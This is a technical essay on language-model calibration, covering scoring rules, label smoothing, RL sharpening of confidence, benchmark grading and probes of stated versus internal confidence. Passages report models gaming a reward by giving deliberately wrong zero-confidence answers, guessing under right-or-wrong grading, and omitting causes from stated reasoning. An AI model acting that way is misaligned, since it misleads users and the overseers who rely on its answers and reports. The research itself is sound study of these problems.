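The Brier and spherical scores have the same optimum as log loss, so in principle a language model could learn the true probabilities from any of the three. But the Brier and spherical scores depend on the probability of every possible text, and there are far too many texts to sum over. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring each token separately. The rule is still strictly proper, because a model that gives the true probability of every next token also gives the true probability of every text.

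The researchers trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with each score. On all three datasets, models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest this is because the training settings came from earlier work with log loss, and because log loss has larger gradients early in training.

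An untrained model gives each of V tokens a probability of about 1/V. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is then about 1 for log loss, 1/√V for the spherical score and 2/V for the Brier score in its original form. With 32,000 tokens, these slopes are about 1, 0.0056 and 0.00006, and the scores performed in the same order. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which reduces the effect of these differences in overall size. But the Brier score still gives very little weight to tokens with low predicted probabilities, which include nearly all tokens at the start of training.

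The alternative scores did better in fine-tuning, after a model had already been trained with log loss. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Using the Brier score instead of log loss raised the model's average translation score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.6 to 20.9.

In a smaller translation model, the Brier and spherical scores improved during this kind of fine-tuning while the log score got much worse. The scores share an optimum, so they can only conflict in a model that is some way from it. This pattern would be expected if the model improved on most tokens but gave a tiny probability to a few that did occur, because the log score penalises this heavily and the Brier score hardly does. Shao and colleagues mainly report output quality, so it isn't clear whether the models also became overconfident.

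*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text by transforming continuous vectors.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes log loss so that it discourages confidence directly. Ordinary training treats the right answer as 100% certain. With label smoothing, the developer gives it a target of slightly less and spreads a small share, ε, evenly over all K options. If the true probability of option k is q_k, the best forecast becomes

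(1 − ε) q_k + ε/K

Under label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, a model minimizes its expected loss by assigning a probability of about 0.54 to a token that comes next 60% of the time, and about 0.90 to one that always does. Label smoothing therefore rewards underconfidence, which no strictly proper scoring rule does.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, worked out what this does to the logits. Under log loss, the slope on the logit of option k is p_k − q_k. Label smoothing adds

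ε (q_k − 1/K)

Training lowers a logit when the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is positive. For the top-ranked option, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, and the extra downward push from label smoothing grows with q_k. The extra push is therefore strongest on the predictions most likely to be right.

| How often the prediction is right | Slope under log loss | Added by smoothing | Total |
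|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.45 |

Training still lowers the bad prediction more than the good one, but label smoothing narrows the difference. If a model fitted the smoothed targets perfectly, this wouldn't matter, because smoothing keeps the true probabilities in the same order. Xia and colleagues argue that the harm arises because real models fit some inputs better than others.

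The researchers tested this mainly on image models, using selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the models trained with label smoothing had to reject nearly every image to keep errors to 1%. In a harder test that mixed photographs with sketches, the researchers accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, or 9,088 images. A model trained on plain log loss made 168 errors among them. Models trained with label smoothing made 470 errors at a smoothing strength of ε = 0.1 and 905 at ε = 0.3.

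Label smoothing lowers a model's confidence and can improve its accuracy and average calibration, but it can also make that confidence less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. The same could be true of a component inside the model that lowers confidence, so a rise in entropy is weak evidence that the component helps.

In the smoothed models, wrong predictions tended to have a higher top logit than correct predictions with the same probability. The softmax discards this information because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size, and using the largest result as the confidence score, recovered much of the lost performance.

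Shao and colleagues also tried smoothing with the Brier and spherical scores and found that these scores barely penalize a model for remaining certain. In their example, there are 100 options and the smoothed target for the right one is 0.901. A model that gives it a probability of 1 has an infinite loss under log loss, but loses only 0.01 under the Brier score and less than 0.0001 under the spherical score. To make smoothing work, the researchers added a logarithmic penalty for options whose probability fell below the smoothed minimum. With the Brier score, this raised average BLEU on ten translation tasks from 33.80 to 34.49.

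### Losses that favour what the model already expects

Some newer losses are designed for fine-tuning a model that already knows a good deal about the task. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of them:

loss = (1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability of the token that came next. As α approaches zero, this becomes log loss. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, the improper linear score with its sign reversed.

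Log loss is essentially the only proper rule that depends on p alone, so the others must distort the forecast. For α between 0 and 1, the expected loss is lowest when

p_i ∝ q_i^(1/(1−α))

This is the true distribution at a temperature of 1 − α. If one token comes next 60% of the time and another comes next the other 40%, the best forecasts are as follows.

| α | Temperature | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
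| 0 (log loss) | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 1 or more | – | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues focused instead on how much each token affects training. The slope on the right token's logit has a size of p^α (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is 0.01, the size is 0.99 under log loss (α = 0) but only 0.0099 when α = 1. With α = 1, the model therefore learns little from tokens it considered unlikely.

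Whether this helps depends on how much the model knows beforehand. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens beforehand | Log loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
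| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

On mathematics, the researchers got a similar improvement by keeping log loss and leaving out tokens the model gave a probability below 0.2. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring low-probability tokens, which in a long worked solution may be little more than one writer's choice of words. On the puzzles, the model gives nearly every token a low probability, so ignoring such tokens leaves it with almost nothing to learn from.

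These tests measured accuracy, which doesn't penalise overconfidence. Li and colleagues suggest that similar losses might help late in pretraining, where web text is noisy. The calculation above implies that these losses would also push next-token probabilities towards overconfidence.

Shao, Xia, Li and their colleagues studied scores, logits and gradients rather than negative heads or entropy neurons, so their results don't show whether a model trained on another loss would form fewer of these components. A direct test would train the same network on the same text with log loss and with the Brier score, then measure suppression in both. If strong pressure near certainty creates suppression components, the Brier model should have fewer or weaker ones. The test should compare the models at similar accuracy, because the Brier model would probably learn more slowly and might have fewer specialised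 components of every kind.

### Why rewarding answers sharpens predictions

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, receives a reward for it, and shifts its probabilities to raise the expected reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The model then maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for reply y, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference model give to replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

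π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and B's is 0.4, which normalize to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. With β = 0.2, A's probability is 0.996.

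If A is the right answer, this is an improvement. It becomes a problem when the model can't tell questions apart. Suppose A is right on 60% of such questions and B on the other 40%, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The calibrated probability for A is 0.6, but the best policy gives A a higher probability.

| Penalty strength β | Best probability for A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
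| 0 (no penalty) | 1.00 |

Without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the expected reward in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is linear in p, the probability of a correct answer. This encourages complete certainty, just as fine-tuning on the loss 1 − p does, and only the penalty counteracts it.

Preference training can make a model favor one reply more strongly than people do. Usually, people choose between two replies, and developers fit rewards so that the difference between the two rewards equals the log odds of people's choices. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model is then trained to earn high reward, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the two replies equal probability. With β = 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.6,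 which matches people's preferences. With β = 0.1, it gives A a probability of 0.98, although 40% of people prefer B. Researchers call the extreme form of this effect, in which the model almost never gives the less popular reply, "preference collapse". A model that has learned to concentrate on one reply may do the same on factual questions and so be overconfident.

### Calibration after post-training

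The best-known example is GPT-4. Calibration charts that OpenAI published in 2023 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that it was noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts in their paper on hallucination. The same pattern appears in more recent models.

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model calibrated as a predictor of text must make some factual errors, so a developer who wants fewer errors after post-training must give up some of that calibration. This doesn't explain the GPT-4 result, because a model choosing among four answers can be calibrated without making up facts.

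*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It calculated confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. The table shows the results on MMLU. Here an entropy of 1 means all the options are equally likely.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Entropy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
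|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 4.4% → 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 1.2% → 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.5% → 5.9% |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, entropy fell and calibration error rose, though some of the changes were small. Llama's calibration error on grade-school science questions, for example, rose only from 8.0% to 8.5%. Qwen and Mistral became much more confident without becoming more accurate, so their rise in calibration error is almost certainly overconfidence. Mistral's accuracy did rise on a set of common-sense questions, from 57% to 69%, but its calibration error still tripled.

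The study can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the released "instruct" version of a model has often been through preference training or reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by starting from a version of Pythia 2.8B that had already been fine-tuned on instructions. The study measured the entropy of each reply's first token, which can be compared fairly between versions because it depends only on the prompt. This entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and the replies became more alike in meaning and style.

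Some of the gain in reward came from this narrowing. Tomihari drew several replies to each prompt from the models before and after reinforcement learning, and kept the best reply from each model. The difference between the models shrank as the number of replies increased, so the earlier model could already produce many of the good replies, and training made them more frequent.

Tomihari also offers an explanation for the rise in confidence. A model's final vectors in different contexts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B. A change to the output matrix that raises a token's score in one context therefore raises it in others too. A model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding its samples should make those tokens even more probable.

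This explanation is incomplete, because the effects cancel on average when rewards are equal. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.6. The model samples it 60% of the time, and each time the update raises its logit in proportion to 0.4. The other 40% of the time, the update lowers its logit in proportion to 0.6. Both products are 0.24, so the average change is zero. For confidence to rise systematically, the favoured tokens must also earn higher rewards than the others, as in the calculation with answers A and B.

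### Entropy neurons before and after post-training

Entropy neurons might explain this overconfidence, since weaker entropy neurons would leave a model more confident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then chose the ten of these that affected the logits most evenly.

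| Base model | Compared with | Entropy neurons in common (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full post-training | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Full post-training | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Full post-training | 9 |

The last layer has thousands of neurons, so this overlap can't be chance. The shared neurons had also barely changed. A ratio combining the size of their weights with the evenness of their effect differed by less than 1% in four of the five comparisons, and by about 2% in Llama-2. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

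That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the comparison covered the neurons' weights and not their activity. A neuron's activation depends on everything that earlier layers have computed. Suppose an entropy neuron in the base model adds a vector as long as the rest of the residual stream, which in the earlier toy example gives the top token a probability of 0.77. If post-training changed the earlier layers so that the neuron was only half as active, the probability would rise to 0.84, even though the neuron's output weights had not changed. The neuron's effect would also weaken if the rest of the residual stream became longer.

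The overlap may also not be specific to entropy neurons. Post-training is short compared with pretraining and usually changes the weights only slightly, so almost any group of neurons chosen by their weights might look stable. Du and colleagues found that other structures also survived post-training, including the direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but that the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed.

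The comparison shows that post-training did not remove these neurons or greatly change what they write. To find out whether the neurons have less effect after post-training, researchers could ablate them in the base and post-trained versions of a model and compare how much the entropy falls. They could also copy the neurons' activations from the base model into the post-trained one and see whether its calibration improves.

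Tomihari found that the overall size of Pythia's output matrix hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and that training this matrix alone did little to raise the reward. Scaling up the whole matrix would sharpen every prediction, but its nearly constant size is evidence against that explanation for the rise in confidence. The rise must therefore involve either the direction of the matrix's rows or the vectors it receives from earlier layers.

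### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because any answer that might be right has a positive expected score and abstaining scores zero.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gets the same 60 right and guesses on the other 40, with a 25% chance of being right each time. The second model scores about 70 and the first scores 60, although the second also gives about 30 wrong answers and the first gives none.

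Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a false statement. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, makes the same case against accuracy as the main measure of progress.

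In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose models and training methods that score well on them. The influence becomes direct when developers use the same right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

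p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.

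Different penalties for wrong answers favour different behaviour. If benchmarks don't state their penalties, a model that often abstains may score best on one test and a model that rarely abstains may score best on another. Stating the confidence threshold in the question allows a model that can assess its own confidence to do best at every threshold.

Testing a model at many thresholds also restores a proper scoring rule. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence c is above the threshold. Its average score is c if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.23 on average if it acts on a confidence of 0.6, which is the best it can do. If it acts on a confidence of 0.9, it scores −0.02. As with log loss, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches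 1.

This kind of grading would reward a model for knowing when to answer, but it wouldn't calibrate the model's token probabilities. At any single threshold, the expected score is an average of the scores for each possible reply, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best reply, even if that reply is "I don't know". A model trained this way could abstain at the right times and still give nearly every token it writes a probability close to 1. It would then have to express its uncertainty in its reply, which is why *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence as a number and adds a Brier score for that number to the reward.

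## Does a model's reported uncertainty reflect its internal confidence, and is suppression dishonest?

The confidence a model states in words draws on internal states that also guide its behaviour, but it is often far higher than the model's accuracy. Researchers can usually get better-calibrated estimates by reading the activations directly. They have not linked this gap to suppression components, and there is no good evidence so far that these components hide something the model believes.

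### Calibration and honesty

Reports of uncertainty are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and honest if they match what the speaker believes, so they can be one without the other. Brier's overconfident weather forecasters may have reported exactly what they thought, which would make them honest but badly calibrated. A forecaster who announces the local average of 30% every day is calibrated, but is dishonest on a day when they privately put the chance of rain at 95%.

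Damani and colleagues trained a language model that comes close to the second case. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers only, and the model's stated confidence was 85% to 100% on every dataset. Its accuracy on a set of common-sense questions happened to be about 90%, so it looked well calibrated there. But its stated confidence barely varied from question to question, so it gave almost no information about any particular answer.

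We need some account of what a model believes before we can call it honest. We could take its beliefs to be the probabilities it gives to tokens, the information researchers can read from its activations, or the confidence its behaviour implies, for example when it declines to answer. Behaviour matters most, because an internal state that has no effect on what the model does is a poor candidate for a belief.

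Statisticians devised proper scoring rules to get people to report their beliefs honestly. Forecasters work out their expected score from their own probabilities, so someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a Brier loss of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%, even if the true chance is 20%. The rule therefore encourages honest reports from the start, but those reports become better calibrated only once the forecaster's beliefs improve.

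Pretraining instead uses log loss to change the network's probabilities themselves, so the network has no separate opinion for the score to draw out. The loss scores only next-token predictions. Suppose that, in some context, half of the writers who give a percentage write "I am 90% sure", 30% write "99%" and 20% write "60%". The loss is lowest when the model gives the three numbers those same probabilities, whether or not the writers were right. A model with perfectly calibrated token probabilities could therefore write "I am 90% sure" before answers that are right 60% of the time. Log loss makes the model's stated confidence track the truth only as far as the writers' confidence did, and theirs depended on what they knew, which may differ from what the model can recall.

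Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't supply the missing incentive, since a reward for right answers is the same whatever confidence the model states.

### Does suppression hide what a model believes?

The argument that suppression is concealment starts with logit lens readings. If these show earlier layers giving an answer a probability of 80% and later layers lowering it to 30%, one might say that the model believed the answer and held it back. Someone who saw only the output would not know that the probability had been higher in earlier layers. The late fall in confidence that researchers found in several models could then look like systematic understatement.

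A prediction read from a middle layer is more like an unfinished calculation than a hidden belief, because later layers still add to it. The corrected prediction may also be more accurate, as when GPT-2 Small suppresses a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".

The known components are also poorly suited to concealment. Head L10H7 suppresses copied statements whether they are true or false, and entropy neurons usually don't change which answer the model ranks first.

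Suppression can make a prediction worse, but that would be an error rather than a lie. It would conceal the model's confidence only if the network kept the original estimate and went on using it. Researchers could test for this by finding an answer whose probability an attention head lowers from 80% to 30%, then checking which figure better predicts the model's other behaviour, such as whether it declines to answer. If the 80% figure did, the model's output would understate a confidence that it still relied on.

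The recent experiments on stated confidence did not test suppression heads in this way, but two of them looked for signs that models represent the right answer internally when they give a wrong one. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They sampled several answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. At every layer of Qwen3-14B they tested, the probe's picks were about as accurate as the most common answer, and far less accurate than those of a perfect judge choosing from the same samples. When the samples included both right and wrong answers, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only about 65% of the time.

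In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer without written reasoning and recorded the probabilities of its candidate answers. When the top answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates. Letting the model reason first corrected only 4% of these errors and led to the same wrong answer in 72% of cases.

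Both tests use answers that reach the output, so they can't rule out the possibility that some late layer completely removes a right answer. They are evidence against the idea that models generally recognise the right answer and withhold it. The question is still open, and Xi and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show.

### Does internal confidence affect what a model does?

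Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose, after temperature scaling. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or any other factor they tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

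GPT-4o followed an explicit threshold less well. When instructed to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it still declined about half the time at 80% confidence.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations. They subtracted the model's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added multiples of the resulting vector to the residual stream on 500 new questions. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

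This is a large effect, but the vector doesn't measure only confidence in an answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the vector partly encodes a tendency to decline. Pushing along it should therefore change how often the model declines, even if confidence in the answer plays a smaller role.

In a separate run, the study gave each of four models its own answer and had it rate the chance that the answer was right. These ratings correlated with the token-based confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. They were worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even when the other was already known.

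In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token-based confidence. Most of the variation they explained in each measure was independent of the other measure. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. A probe on the activations predicted correctness no better than token-based confidence did, ranking right answers above wrong ones 59% of the time, compared with 62% for token-based confidence.

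### What does stated confidence measure?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B gathers information from the tokens of its answer, stores it at the token straight after the answer, and retrieves it when it states a confidence rating. So the model doesn't make up the rating at the moment it has to state one, as a model could in principle do.

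The best evidence comes from swapping activations between questions. The researchers took the activations at that storage token from a question with low stated confidence and put them into a run on a question with high stated confidence. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a smaller effect, so the activations contained information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer. They also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

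It is less clear what this stored information represents. The researchers described it as an evaluation of the answer's quality. A later paper by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that it has more to do with whether the model will stand by the answer. In that study, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know".

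Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The measure is how often confidence ranks a pair of cases correctly, for example, by scoring a right answer above a wrong one. Across 46 comparisons, this rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the decision than for correctness. Token-based confidence showed no consistent difference.

Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model commits to an answer whenever its estimate is above some threshold, the estimate will predict that decision almost perfectly, but it will predict whether the answer is correct less well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could account for. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still ranked committed answers above withheld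 ones, typically 64% of the time. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

This test uses token-based confidence as a proxy for the evidence behind an answer. That assumption is weaker for models that reason before answering, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token-based confidence in four of seven comparisons. But if the conclusion holds, "I am 90% sure" mainly reports how ready the model is to commit to its answer. Such a report could be honest and still mislead readers, who take it as the chance that the answer is right.

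### Activations often give better estimates

Probes on a model's activations are usually much better calibrated than the confidence the model states.

| Model | Questions | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 66.1% | 7.5% |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | News forecasts | 9.3% | 4.4% |
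| GLM-4.7-Flash | News forecasts | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | News forecasts | 25.5% | 10.2% |

The first three rows are from Xi and colleagues, who trained their probe only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of these correctly but only 27% of EntityQuestions. A probe that had just learned to predict 73% would have been off by 46 percentage points on EntityQuestions. Their probe was off by 1.4 points, so it must have learned how likely the model was to know each answer.

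This doesn't show that the model had computed the lower figure and withheld it. The researchers trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, so the probe learned how internal states relate to accuracy, which the model may never have learned. In the Eternis model, which was trained for forecasting, the probe and the stated probability each ranked right forecasts above wrong ones about 76% of the time. The probe's only advantage was that its probabilities were closer to the actual accuracy. When the model stated a probability of 93%, its forecast was right 70% of the time.

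The forecasting model sometimes left information that affected its forecast out of its written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from its prompts, and in 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. The output of a probe on the model's activations moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model usually accepted and cited it. It accepted the article without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions.

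The paper's name for these probes, "lie detectors", is too strong, because the change in the forecast was visible and the reasoning left out only its cause. A model can omit a cause because nothing in its training made it report one.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated strongly with how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts (r = 0.80). A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

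The right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02. Two probes at right angles can also give the same readings. For example, if two entries of the activation are always equal, a probe that reads only the first always agrees with a probe that reads only the second, even though the probes are at right angles.

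Miao and Ungar also compared the activation directions for high accuracy and high stated confidence under different prompts. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. The two extremes come from different layers, but the change of sign suggests that solving a problem interferes with rating confidence. The researchers also cut the calibration error by a factor of four to seven by pushing the activations until the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate.

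A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the entries in an activation were enough to predict, before a model started its answer, whether the answer would be right. Setting the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 37%. Zeroing random entries in that layer did not reduce accuracy. The model therefore seems to need these entries, but perhaps not for their information about whether the answer will be right. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen entries may simply be ones with unusually large values.

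### Rewarding an honest number

Developers can extend a proper scoring rule to the confidence a model states. In the method that Damani and colleagues propose, the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average of (q − y)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

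p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. An honest report then has an expected reward of p², which is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance. Because this reward rises with p, it doesn't favor choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to calibrate.

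Without the first term of the reward, y, the best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. When the researchers trained a model on the calibration term alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings back some of this problem. An honest report then earns, on average,

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, log |
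|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The general condition depends on how large the loss can get. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ, and S(q, y) is the loss on the stated confidence. As p rises, the reward for an honest report changes at a rate of

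λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

λ must be at least as large as the difference in brackets at every p if likelier answers are always to have at least as high an expected reward. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough, although a larger one makes the problem rarer. With λ = 5, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward only than answers with less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

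This problem doesn't arise in pretraining, although log loss is unbounded there too. The training text fixes which token comes next, so the model can't lower its loss by choosing something easier to predict. In reinforcement learning it can, because it chooses the answer whose correctness it has to predict.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simple game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. When trained with the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2%.

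The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The log version reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 7%, slightly worse than the Brier version. A possible reason for the lack of collapse is that models rarely give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence to an ordinary question, so training has few chances to reward it.

The Brier reward is also closely related to grading with a confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives a score of y − t for answering at threshold t and 0 for abstaining, then adds up the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model with confidence q that answers whenever q is at least t gets a total of qy − q²/2, which is half the Brier reward. The penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1 at any threshold, whereas it has no upper limit in the grading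 scheme of Kalai and colleagues.

### Results and limits

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Measure | Base model | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
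| ECE, HotpotQA | 53% | 37% | 3% |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other datasets | 40% | 46% | 21% |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets it halved the error, which was still large. The model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The gain was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 23% with the Brier term and 36% without it.

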